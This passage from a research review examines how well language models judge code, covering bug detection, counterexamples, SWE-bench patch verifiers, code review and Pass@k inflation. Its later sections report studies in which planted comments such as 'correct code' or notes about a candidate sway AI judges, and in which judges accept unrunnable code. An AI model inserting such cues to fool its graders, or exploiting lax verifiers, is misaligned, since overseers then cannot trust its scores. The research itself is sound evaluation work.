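A last test used 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5 had accepted. Each function had two altered versions, one with an inserted bug and one that was written differently but behaved the same, for instance with a renamed variable or another kind of loop. Both models rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions. But GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the equivalent Java versions and 36% of the Python ones, while GPT-3.5 rejected 46% and 54%. Part of the models' success with the bugs may therefore come from a tendency to reject altered code. GPT-4-turbo caught inserted bugs far more often than mistakes models had made themselves, much as reward models did with altered tokens in RewardBench.

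The eight models wrote and judged code for the same problems, and the published results for code show that they judged poorly. Those results don't separate the problems a judge had solved from those it hadn't, so they don't show whether solving a problem helped a model judge code for it.

### Finding an input that breaks the program

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduces REFUTE, a benchmark with a harder task. The model receives an incorrect program from a programming contest and must find a counterexample, an input on which the program fails.

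As in UOJ-Bench, every program is wrong, so a model that always answered "wrong" would get every verdict right. But it would not produce any counterexamples, and running the program on a proposed input shows whether it is one. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for a similar task: the input must obey the problem's rules, a verified solution must handle it correctly, and the program under attack must fail on it.

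Random guessing can still succeed if a program fails often enough. Any even number breaks the staircase candidate, so half of all guesses would work. Sinha and colleagues therefore left out programs that random tests could break. The remaining programs fail only on particular inputs, so a lucky guess is unlikely. This exclusion also makes REFUTE harder than a random sample of wrong programs, so success rates on it are a poor guide to success on wrong code in general.

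OpenAI's thinking model o3-mini found counterexamples for 8.6% of the programs. Sinha and colleagues estimated that it could solve 48.7% of the problems. They based this estimate on ratings from Codeforces, a contest website that rates contestants and problems on the same scale. The estimate gives the number of problems the model should solve, but not which ones.

Even so, the two percentages put an upper limit on how often o3-mini refuted wrong programs for problems it could solve. If the 48.7% estimate is right and the programs are spread evenly over the problems, that limit is 8.6 / 48.7, or 18%, which o3-mini would reach only if every counterexample it found was for a problem it could solve.

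The researchers also gave o3-mini a correct solution to the problem along with the wrong program. Its success rate rose only from 8.6% to 9.3%, so the lack of a solution was hardly what held it back on these programs.

A model that fails to produce a counterexample may still have seen the fault but been unable to construct an input that triggers it. Some programs rely on hashing, which turns long pieces of data into short numbers, and fail only when two different pieces produce the same number. Shi and colleagues built a dedicated tool to find such collisions. Other faults appear only on inputs with 100,000 items, which a model can't easily write out item by item. Shi and colleagues say that constructing a counterexample is often no easier than solving the original problem. The 8.6% may therefore be far below the share of programs that o3-mini would have recognized as wrong.

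CodeHacker, a system in which a language model attacks contest programs that passed a weaker set of tests but failed the official one, provides newer results on thinking. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 23.76% of the programs without thinking, and about 2.7 times as many with it. The ability to find counterexamples therefore depends heavily on whether the model reasons at length, but the gap between solving and refuting may not have narrowed, since thinking usually helps models solve problems too. These rates are not comparable with those in REFUTE, because the programs are different and CodeHacker can run code and make several attempts.

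### What "solves but misjudges" shows

A model could solve a problem and then misjudge code for it even if both tasks use the same skill. It may have solved the problem by luck, it may not have worked out a solution while judging, or its own solution may be too different from the code it is judging to help much.

Luck is a serious objection to any comparison based on one attempt per problem. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will sometimes succeed when it writes the code and then fail to find the solution again when it judges code for the same problem. Gu and colleagues largely rule out this explanation for their models, because they measured pass rates over many attempts and found that the models judged no better on problems with high pass rates. Luck in solving also can't explain o3-mini's failures in REFUTE, at least when the model was given a correct solution.

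It is harder to rule out that the judge never tried to solve the problem. The worked examples in the judging prompt that Gu and colleagues used go through what the candidate does without first deriving a solution. The newer prompt in *$V_1$* (2026) tells the judge to trace both programs on test cases but doesn't tell it to write its own solution. The CoderEval study doesn't rule out this explanation either. REFUTE does, but only for counterexamples, since even a judge given a ready-made solution rarely found a counterexample. For verdicts, the only evidence is a small test in JudgeBench, where telling GPT-4o to write its own answer first made little difference on code.

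Outside programming, getting the judge to solve the question seems to matter more. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested models on pairs of answers to maths, science and general-knowledge questions. The models misjudged 14.9% to 35.2% of the pairs for questions they could solve. Sun and colleagues attribute this gap to the models getting worse at solving questions when they have to judge. They then trained a model with rewards for both solving the question while judging and reaching the right verdict. This reduced that share of misjudged pairs by 16.2%, compared with 6.9% when they rewarded only the verdict.

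With the correct answer in the prompt, all the models in that study judged about 95% of the pairs correctly. In REFUTE, providing a correct solution made almost no difference. The tasks are very different, since choosing between two answers is much easier than finding an input that makes a program fail when the program was chosen because its fault is well hidden. But the results are also consistent with the idea that a solution helps only if the judge can compare it with the candidate. If the answer to a maths question is 12, a judge only has to check which response ends in 12. Programs are harder to compare, because two of them may use different methods and still do the same thing, or look almost identical and differ on a single input.

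None of the three main studies varied how much the candidate differed from the judge's own solution, so none can rule out this explanation. Gu and colleagues provide some evidence against it. A model's correct programs probably resemble its own counterfeits more than they resemble other models' counterfeits, yet the models were no better at judging their own.

Even if this explanation is right, judging code is a different skill from writing it, because a judge has to follow someone else's method. In the execution test, the models often predicted what a program should do when asked what it actually did, which points to a specific weakness in following code. For the older models, then, there is fairly good evidence that judging takes more than the ability to solve the problem. The two abilities may still be related, because models that are better at solving problems may also be better at following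 other people's code.

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) separates such causes more cleanly. A model writes several programs per problem, then writes tests and uses them to choose one of the programs. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, the model writes at least one correct program for 80, its tests can distinguish a correct program from the wrong ones for 70, and it chooses a correct program for 60. Of its 40 failures, 20 happened because it wrote no correct program, 10 because its tests were too weak, and 10 because it used the test results poorly. Tests would be too weak, for example, if the only ones for the staircase problem were N = 1 and N = 3. The correct program and the faulty candidate would give the same results, so no rule for choosing between them could help.

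## Judging patches to real repositories

The benchmarks covered so far use short, self-contained programs, but models now also write patches, which are sets of edits to the files of an existing project (its repository). Fewer researchers have tested how well models judge patches. Only five of the 42 studies that He and colleagues reviewed dealt with patches.

Suppose a repository contains the faulty staircase function, and a user reports that it returns 1 for two stairs. A model submits this patch:

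```diff
 def count_ways(n):
-    return (n + 1) // 2
+    return n // 2 + 1
```

The new line is correct, and a judge that sees only the patch would probably accept it. But a function in another file may already add one to the result for every even N to work around the original bug. After the patch, that function's result is one too high for every even N. A judge can discover this only by reading the other file or running the project's tests.

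Most of the research uses SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 issues (mostly bug reports) from Python projects on GitHub, or SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 that people screened. A coding agent, a model that can search and edit files and run commands, receives an issue and the repository and submits a patch. The patch resolves the issue if it passes tests that the original code failed, without breaking tests that the code already passed. The share of issues an agent resolves is its generation score, and the test results supply the labels for judges.

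### Judging a patch by reading it

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested recent models as judges of 8,743 patches for 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from 35 agents that all run the same simple program, mini-SWE-agent, with different models or settings. Each agent resolved between 20.0% and 77.6% of the issues. The judges received the issue, the patch and the repository's name, and could not open other files or run anything.

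| Judge | Failed patches accepted | Range over the agents | Working patches rejected | Average accuracy over the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% | 62% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% | 69% |

(The error rates are medians over the 35 agents, and the last column is calculated from them.)

A judge that accepted every patch would score 50% in the last column. All three judges score higher, so they have some skill, but plain accuracy would not show this. Accepting every patch from the best agent would be right 77.6% of the time. At the median error rates, Gemini would be right on 77.8% of that agent's patches and GPT-6 Sol on only 73.8%, although GPT-6 Sol is better at telling working patches from failed ones.

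The judges were also not fully consistent. When Li gave them 100 of the same patches again, 86% to 91% of the verdicts stayed the same.

On the same issues, all three judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed patches from the weaker half. The more issues an agent resolved, the more often the judges tended to accept its failed patches, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. Li later found the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.94, for eight agents built on a different program, OpenHands.

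This can make an upgrade look better than it is. After one change to an agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of issues it resolved fell by 0.4 points according to the tests, but rose by 8.0 points according to GPT-5 mini and 9.6 according to GPT-6 Sol. The judges were more reliable for broad rankings. Their rankings had Kendall correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 with the ranking by test results, so they ordered roughly 86% to 90% of all pairs of agents correctly.

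Judges given additional material can make other mistakes. In *PATCHEVAL* (2025), model judges agreed with test results on about 80% of fixes for security vulnerabilities, but sometimes rejected a working fix because it was written differently from the original developers' fix. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge with a list of requirements for each patch rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed tests for the reported bug. Many of the rejected patches may have had real faults that the tests missed, but for five of them the judge reported a compilation error in code that had already run.

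### When the tests are wrong

Some of the failed patches that Li's judges accepted may be correct. Suppose an issue says the staircase function should reject negative numbers, and the test requires an error with the exact text "N must not be negative". A patch that words the error differently resolves the issue but fails the test, so a judge loses a point for correctly accepting it.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified for such faults and published the results in February 2026 without peer review. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. Faulty tests are probably rarer among the other problems, since models solve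 those more often.

Other tests are too weak to catch incorrect patches. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed before. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped to fifth place.

But stronger tests can also be wrong. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a similar audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of issues for training agents. Two authors examined 15 patches that the audit marked as wrong although they passed the original tests. One agreed with the audit on 10 patches and the other on 12.

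If 10% of the labels in a benchmark are wrong, a perfect judge scores 90%. A judge that is right about 80% of the patches, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the labels, scores

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

The effect on the rate of accepted failures can be far larger. Suppose that faulty tests reject a tenth of all correct patches, and that two agents each submit 100 patches:

| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
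|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 90 | 30 |
| Correct patches that fail a faulty test | 9 | 3 |
| All patches that fail | 19 | 73 |
| Share of failures that a perfect judge accepts | 47% | 4% |

Faulty tests could produce the same pattern that Li found. If they rejected a strong agent's correct patch, a perfect judge would accept it and seem to be fooled. Comparing agents on the same issues does not rule this out, because when a strong agent fails an issue with a faulty test, its patch is more likely to be correct than a weak agent's.

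Li checked for this by having another model, GPT-5.5, examine 489 of the patches. Li gave it the developers' fix and the tests, but not the test results or the judges' verdicts.

| | GPT-5.5 disagreed with the label |
|---|---|
| Failed the tests, accepted by at least two judges | 41 of 175 (23%) |
| Passed the tests, rejected by at least two judges | 86 of 175 (49%) |
| All three judges agreed with the tests | 4 of 139 (3%) |

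GPT-5.5 did not disagree with the labels more often on the failures of strong agents, so faulty labels probably don't explain the pattern. Correcting for its disagreements lowered the average rate of accepted failures by only two to four points, depending on the judge, so most of those acceptances seem to be real mistakes. But GPT-5.5 may miss the same errors as the judges, and no person has checked these labels yet.

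Li's judges also accepted failed patches less often when many other agents had resolved the issue. The acceptance rate was an estimated 38 to 48 points lower for an issue that all the other agents resolved than for one that none of them did. Bad patches may be easier to recognize when the issue is easy. That would differ from Gu and colleagues' finding that, on short problems, judges did no better on the ones they usually solved. However, issues that no agent resolves are the most likely to have faulty tests, so the judges may have been right to accept some of the "failures".

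### Choosing one of several patches

Developers can run an agent several times and have a verifier, a judge trained for this purpose, choose one of the patches. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared verifiers that read code with verifiers that run it. Its agent made 26 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified, and at least one attempt succeeded for 64.4% of the issues.

| How the patch is chosen | Issues resolved |
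|---|---|
| No choice, one attempt | 34.4% |
| Reading the patch | 37.6% |
| Reading the patch and the agent's record | 42.8% |
| Running tests | 43.7% |
| Reading both and running tests | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% |

For the verifier that reads, Jain and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer "yes" or "no". Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of both answers. The other verifier writes tests for the issue, runs them on each patch and counts how many pass. It also checks whether each patch breaks existing tests.

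Running tests alone was hardly better than reading, because for most issues fewer than 20% of the new tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patches from the incorrect ones. A few tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones.

The combined method first keeps only the patches with the highest reading scores and those that do best on the existing tests. It then adds the reading score, which lies between 0 and 1, to the number of new tests passed. If two patches pass seven new tests each and have reading scores of 0.4 and 0.9, their totals are 7.4 and 7.9, so the reading score breaks the tie. The reading score can't outweigh a test, so a patch that passes only six ranks below both.

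Even the verifier that only reads gets some help from execution. The agent's record contains its thoughts, its commands and the output of those commands, which can include test results. Jain and colleagues warn that the verifier may trust the agent's optimistic remarks instead of examining the patch. To test this, they trained versions with less input:

| Input to the verifier | Accuracy | Issues resolved |
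|---|---|---|
| Patch and full record | 71.82% | 42.8% |
| Patch and record without the agent's thoughts | 68.77% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.01% | 37.6% |

Removing the agent's thoughts accounted for most of the loss in accuracy, but it lowered the share of issues resolved by only 1.4 points, or seven issues out of 500. Removing the rest of the record lowered that share by another 3.8 points. The commands and their output probably matter more for choosing a patch than the agent's opinion of its work.

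Li tested the agent's opinion more directly by adding its final message to the patch. This changed the share of failed patches each judge accepted by −1.5 to +0.6 points, which is within chance variation. The two results don't conflict, because Li's judges were general-purpose models that had not learned from agents' records which remarks tend to accompany success.

### A stronger verifier that does not run code

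In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a larger verifier of the same name that reads the patch and the whole record. They compared it with older verifiers on 32 attempts per issue by each of three agents, two of which are in the table below. They report the share of issues resolved and the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

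| Verifier | Runs tests | Qwen3-Coder-Flash: AUC | Qwen3-Coder-Flash: resolved | Qwen3-Coder-Max: AUC | Qwen3-Coder-Max: resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt | – | – | 51.6% | – | 67.0% |
| Agentless | yes | – | 52.6% | – | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE, test version | yes | – | 54.6% | – | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE, reading version | no | 0.758 | 53.2% | 0.740 | 66.2% |
| SWE-Gym | no | 0.776 | 51.2% | 0.752 | 65.4% |
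| SWE-RM | no | 0.783 | 62.0% | 0.768 | 74.6% |

SWE-RM raised the share of resolved issues by 10.4 and 7.6 percentage points, more than either verifier that ran tests did. Running code helps a judge only if its tests separate good patches from bad ones.

SWE-Gym's verifier has almost the same AUC as SWE-RM on the Flash attempts, yet choosing with it was no better than making a single attempt. The way Shum and colleagues calculate AUC, over all attempts at all issues together, may explain this. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts at easy issues and 10% of its attempts at hard ones, with equal numbers of both. A verifier that ignores the patch and gives every attempt at an easy issue a high score and every attempt at a hard one a low score has an AUC of

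0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

A verifier that scores patches only by how easy the issue is would be useless for choosing among attempts at the same issue, because they would all get the same score. It could still get a high AUC on a set that pools patches from different issues, so a high AUC on such a set may only mean that the verifier recognizes easy issues.

SWE-RM also accepts much longer inputs than older reading verifiers, most of which had a limit of about 32,000 tokens, enough for only 12.5% of these records. With that limit, SWE-RM would have resolved 67.4% of the issues with Qwen3-Coder-Max, about the same as a single attempt. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it resolved 74.4%. Some of its lead may come from processing the whole record.

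A verifier can be good at choosing patches and still be unsuitable for training. Two early versions of SWE-RM improved the choice of patches by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but when Shum and colleagues used them as reward models, training progressed smoothly with one and collapsed with the other. The version that failed had an AUC 0.095 lower, and its scores reflected the probability of success much less accurately. An agent trained with both the final SWE-RM's scores and test results resolved 54.8% of issues, compared with 51.8% for one trained on test results alone.

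Shum and colleagues trained both their agent and SWE-RM from the base model Qwen3-30B-A3B, which also allows a rough comparison of writing and judging. The agent resolved at most 54.8% of the issues, while SWE-RM raised Qwen3-Coder-Max's resolution rate from 67.0% to 74.6%. A model can therefore help choose among patches by a much better writer, similar to how the CTRL critic improved GPT-4o's programs. However, the agent and SWE-RM were trained differently, so this is weak evidence of how well a single model does both tasks.

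*SWE-World* (2026) describes a verifier that predicts a test report without running tests. When it chose among eight attempts, the share of resolved issues rose from 55.0% to 68.2%. Verifiers from R2E-Gym and OpenHands reached 59.4% and 59.6% on the same attempts. Predicting the report may force the verifier to trace what the code does, although differences in training could also explain its lead.

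Researchers have also begun to score the tests that agents write. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) runs these tests on 82,579 patches for 619 tasks and measures how often they accept correct patches and how often they reject wrong ones.

### Finding a defect in a code review

All the judges above are given the issue that a patch should resolve. A code reviewer receives a pull request, a proposed change to a repository, and has to notice a defect that nobody has reported yet.

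In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built a code-review task from SWE-bench Verified. For each issue, they traced the lines that developers later fixed back to the pull request that had introduced them. This produced 174 pull requests, each with one known defect. A model reviews the changes without running the code, and three other models decide whether any of its comments identifies the defect.

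The best reviewers, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2, found 33.7% and 33.0% of the defects when they criticized and revised their own reviews. Without this step, they found about 23% and 29%, so the larger model's lead disappeared when both revised their reviews. Both found almost half of the severe defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial review tool, found only 8.1% of all defects, although the graders rated 78.0% of its comments as useful.

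Pereira and colleagues expected models that resolve more issues to be better reviewers, and both GPT-5 models did find more defects than two smaller open models, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B. This fits the idea that models that write code well also judge it well, but four models are too few to establish it. The share of defects found is also not directly comparable to the share of issues resolved, because an agent resolving an issue starts from a description of the problem, while a reviewer has to discover it.

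Every pull request in this set contains a defect, so the set can't measure false alarms. Other benchmarks include clean changes. *SWR-Bench* (2025) counts any comment on a clean pull request as a false alarm. *Sphinx* (2026) has 450 faulty and 50 clean changes for each programming language, so a model that always reported a defect would be right 90% of the time.

*From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tests reviews over several rounds of changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 in most programming languages. Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 scored lower because they reported too few defects and missed many, so the ranking may partly reflect how cautious the models were about reporting defects, as it did in CriticBench.

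The labels in code review are less certain than test results, because someone has to decide whether a comment describes the known defect. Pereira and colleagues had three experienced developers label 60 comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three graders, agreed with the developers' majority label on 71.7% of them, while agreement between pairs of developers ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. The graders gave different absolute scores but mostly agreed on which reviewer was better, so comparisons under the same grader are more reliable than the absolute scores.

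## Judges tested with misleading comments and invalid programs

A judging score is meaningful only if the verdicts depend on what the programs do. They should stay the same when only a program's appearance changes, and change when the program stops working. Two studies tested whether comments, names and notes in the prompt sway a judge. A third found, partly by accident, that a judge could fail to notice that code cannot run.

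### Comments, names and unused code

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong programs that people had submitted to beginner contests on the website AtCoder. The programs were in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. The researchers removed all comments, then made one of six changes that don't affect what a program returns:

| Change | What the researchers added or replaced |
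|---|---|
| Claim | the comment "correct code" at the top |
| Expert | a comment that a skilled programmer wrote the code |
| Beginner | a comment that a novice wrote it and it may not work |
| False description | two or three comments that misstate what the code does |
| Random names | a random string of 24 letters for each variable name |
| Unused function | a function that the program never calls |

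With "correct code" written above it, the faulty staircase function still returns 1 for N = 2, so a judge should still reject it.

Six models judged one program at a time, reasoning briefly before each verdict. In each cell of the table below, the first number is for correct programs and the second is for wrong ones. The top row shows the percentage judged correctly without any change, and the other rows show how many percentage points each change added or removed. All figures are averages over the five languages, calculated from the published results.

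| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 86.5 / 59.5 | 43.8 / 89.5 | 79.7 / 65.2 | 66.0 / 79.4 | 52.6 / 79.2 | 20.9 / 90.1 |
| Claim | +6.3 / −11.0 | +11.1 / −8.0 | +8.4 / −9.9 | +16.2 / −16.8 | +26.8 / −22.5 | +33.2 / −24.5 |
| Expert | +1.3 / −2.1 | +0.6 / −0.9 | +1.2 / −0.3 | −1.8 / +0.2 | −2.1 / +1.1 | +1.0 / −0.1 |
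| Beginner | −5.2 / +6.3 | −14.3 / +5.2 | −3.0 / +4.0 | −12.4 / +6.2 | −1.5 / +0.8 | −4.1 / +4.0 |
| False description | −24.5 / +17.2 | −25.7 / +6.5 | −15.5 / +9.4 | −17.5 / +5.8 | −27.4 / +10.8 | −16.3 / +7.1 |
| Random names | −0.3 / −4.5 | +1.1 / −4.2 | +3.8 / −7.2 | +5.3 / −10.0 | 0.0 / −2.3 | +1.3 / −1.2 |
| Unused function | −4.3 / +1.0 | −3.1 / +0.6 | +3.6 / −2.4 | −0.1 / −2.1 | −2.4 / −2.6 | −2.0 / −3.1 |

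The words "correct code" in a comment made every judge accept more programs, whether right or wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 37% of the wrong programs, up from 21%. It also accepted more of the correct ones, so its average accuracy across the two classes barely changed, from 72.7% to 72.4%. Llama 3.1 70B's average rose by two points because the comment offset its tendency to reject too many programs. Average accuracy alone therefore hides almost all of the effect.

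False descriptions harmed the judges' performance more. All six judges accepted far fewer correct programs, and their average accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points. In one example, the judge repeated the false comment in its reasoning and used it to justify rejecting a working program.

A judge that is unsure about a program has some reason to consider its comments, since code that its author doubts is probably wrong more often than other code. In this test, the researchers added the comments to correct and wrong programs alike, so the comments gave no evidence about whether a program was correct. A judge that could work out what each program does would not have needed them.

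Moon and colleagues conclude that larger models are not more resistant. False descriptions shifted GPT-4o's verdicts more than GPT-4o mini's, and Llama 70B's more than Llama 8B's. The Llama comparison is weak evidence because the 8B model accepted only 21% of the correct programs to begin with, so its acceptance rate could not fall by the 27 points that the larger model lost. The "correct code" comment shifted the smaller model's verdicts slightly more in each pair.

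In further tests on Python programs, Gemini accepted 36.5% of the wrong programs when they had no unused functions and 53% when they had eight. Random variable names of two or more letters also made Gemini judge programs more favourably, and longer names strengthened the effect, although people would probably find such code harder to read.

The researchers then had Gemini write test cases and trace the program on each one before giving a verdict. False descriptions now lowered its accuracy on correct programs by only 3.3 points, instead of 10.8. But its average accuracy on unchanged programs fell from 71.6% to 66.75%, and the "correct code" comment still influenced its verdicts on correct programs almost as much as before. Gemini did not run the tests, so it could still misread the program while tracing it.

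None of the six judges is a thinking model, and all date from early 2025 or before. The test therefore doesn't show how easily such comments would sway the leading models of 2026.

### Notes about the two candidates

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard left the programs unchanged and added notes to the prompts for CodeJudgeBench's three tasks. The eleven notes described the candidates without giving evidence about the code. For example, one linked the first candidate to an expert handbook, while others said that 90% of developers preferred its style, that the well-known model AlphaCode2 had produced it, or that it came from the judge's own model family.

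The notes always singled out the first candidate, so one that attracts the judge raises accuracy when the first program is correct and lowers it when the second is. These are some of the results for choosing between programs:

| Note about the first program | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B: correct first | Correct second | Average | Qwen3-4B: correct first | Correct second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
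| None | 61.0 | 44.3 | 52.6 | 67.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78.1 | 23.9 | 51.0 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| Is a refined revision | 86.9 | 16.8 | 51.9 | 76.7 | 65.5 | 71.1 |
| Has a confident tone | 92.6 | 8.4 | 50.5 | 76.4 | 66.9 | 71.6 |
| Is long and detailed | 30.4 | 72.1 | 51.2 | 57.6 | 80.2 | 68.9 |

Qwen2.5-Coder-3B averaged 52.6% without a note, so it could barely tell the programs apart. With a note that the first answer had a confident tone, it chose that answer about 92% of the time. The note also made its verdicts more consistent. In two runs on the same pairs, it repeated its verdict 59% of the time without the note and 86% with it, so consistent verdicts don't prove that a model judges well.

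The notes can change which model ranks first if each pair is shown in only one order. If the correct program were always shown first, Qwen3-4B would lead Qwen2.5-Coder-3B by 6.5 points without a note but trail it by 16 with the note about tone. When scores are averaged over both orders, Qwen3-4B leads under every note and on all three tasks. Averaging therefore keeps the ranking of these two models the same, but it hides how easily a note can change a single verdict.

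Missing answers could still reverse the ranking. Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict on only 48.9% of this task's inputs, compared with 99.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. If those rates also held for inputs without a note, and every missing answer counted as an error, Qwen3-4B would score about 35% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B about 52%.

The published results also include an unspecified GPT model, tested only with the correct answer first. With the note about tone, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B reportedly ranks first on all three tasks, ahead of GPT. Without a note, it ranks last on programs and repairs and second on tests. But the GPT figures can't be trusted. GPT's overall scores are always 12.48 points above Qwen3-4B's for programs, 8.50 above for repairs and 19.03 above for tests. This holds to the second decimal place for all 36 scores, which would almost never happen if the two models had been tested separately. The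 cause may be an error in preparing the results. Until someone explains the pattern, these figures are not evidence that such notes sway a stronger judge. Nor is the reported fall in GPT's score from 77.46% to 62.51% on test generation, which the paper's introduction also attributes to the wrong note.

### Code that cannot run

A judge should change its verdict when a change breaks the program. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) compared the solutions that three versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct wrote for 421 short Python problems from HumanEval and MBPP. One version was the ordinary model. The other two were trained further, one with rewards from tests and the other with rewards from a language model acting as judge.

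In an earlier run, fewer than 1% of each model's answers were invalid, meaning that they were empty or Python could not parse them. When Fetanat ran the released models again, the ordinary model still produced 0.4% invalid answers, but the two trained models produced 63% and 67%. Most of the invalid answers had an extra closing bracket, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`. The cause is unknown. It may not be the training, since almost all the answers saved from the earlier run were valid. The model files or the way they were loaded may have changed.

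The judge was Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. It was given the problem, a reference solution and the answer, and had to reply with only 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, without writing out any reasoning first. When it judged answers from the model trained with a judge, Qwen accepted 60.56% of the invalid ones and 83.35% of the valid ones. More than half of the answers it accepted could not run.

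Yet this model's Pass@32 score, the estimated chance that the judge accepts at least one of 32 answers to a problem, fell only from 96.67% to 93.95%. The table shows how the scores in the later run depend on the number of attempts:

| | 1 attempt | 32 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, judge | 84.12 | 96.10 | 97.15 |
| Judge-trained model, judge | 68.10 | 93.95 | 96.44 |
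| Judge-trained model, judge and syntax check | 27.59 | 58.74 | 66.51 |
| Judge-trained model, tests | 11.42 | 24.73 | 28.27 |

The judge's scores for the ordinary and the damaged model differ by 16 points with one attempt and by less than one point with 128 attempts.

The gap between 96.44% and 28.27% overstates the judge's mistakes. MBPP's problem descriptions leave out the function name that the tests expect, so a working function with a different name fails. When Fetanat supplied the names, the ordinary model's Pass@128 on MBPP rose from 12.45% to 79.38%. The judge was therefore probably correct to accept some of the answers that failed the tests.

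The syntax check gives a firmer figure. The judge accepted at least one answer on 406 of the 421 problems. On 280 of those, it accepted at least one valid answer. On the other 126, about 30% of all 421 problems, every answer it accepted was code that Python cannot run.

A controlled test leads to the same conclusion without relying on the damaged models. Fetanat added an extra bracket to nearly all of the ordinary model's answers, so that none of them could run. The judge's Pass@32 should have fallen to zero, but it fell only from 96.20% to 91.92%.

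### Why many attempts magnify false acceptances

If a judge accepts a wrong answer with probability f, and its errors are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one of k wrong answers is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a judge accepts 3% of incorrect programs, the chance that it accepts at least one is 3% with one attempt, 62% with 32 independent attempts and about 98% (1 − 0.97^128) with 128. With 128 attempts per problem, a model that never wrote a correct program would therefore still seem to solve nearly every problem.

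Real errors are not independent. The judge accepted 68.10% of the damaged model's single answers. If its verdicts had been independent, it would almost certainly have accepted at least one of 32 answers to every problem. It did so for only about 94% of the problems, so it evidently rejected nearly all the answers to some of them. In the extreme case, a judge with a false-acceptance rate of 3% would accept every wrong answer to 3% of the problems and none to the rest. The model's score would then stay at 3% however many attempts it made.

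False acceptances also matter when a developer has a model try repeatedly until the judge approves. Suppose a share a of a model's attempts at a problem is correct and the judge accepts every correct answer. With independent attempts, the first accepted answer is correct with probability

a / (a + f(1 − a))

For f = 3%, this is 89% if a is 20%, but only 40% if a is 2%. More attempts make the judge more likely to accept an answer, but they don't make that answer more likely to be correct, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of attempts.

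Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this kind of limit even for unit tests, which also let some faulty programs through. When they counted the harm of false positives, the best number of attempts was often below ten. They also found a strong correlation between a model's accuracy on its first attempt and its false positive rate, and concluded that a weak model can't match a sufficiently strong one just by making more attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirms the correlation on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and CodeContests, and its model of repeated attempts allows for correlated verdicts.

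### Would a stronger judge do better?

Fetanat also tried a weaker judge, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. It accepted 30.4% of the judge-trained model's invalid answers, half as many as the 72B model, and the Pass@32 it gave that model fell by about 16 points between the two runs. So a larger judge isn't always better at detecting broken syntax. Both judges belong to the same family, so the comparison doesn't show whether this holds in other families.

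The acceptance rate would probably be lower than 60% with current thinking models, because a judge that reasons at length would probably notice more of these errors, though nobody has tested this on Fetanat's answers. The original judge had to answer with one character, so it couldn't check the code step by step. The reference solution may also have led it to compare the general method and overlook the bracket.

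Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false acceptance for any judge that sometimes accepts invalid code. To keep that chance below 5% over 128 independent attempts, a judge would need a false-acceptance rate of at most 0.04% per attempt. The recent models that Li tested on patches accepted between 40% and 66% of the failing ones. Those faults are much harder to see than a surplus bracket, and some of the labels may be wrong, but the rates are about a thousand times too high.

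### What a judging benchmark would need

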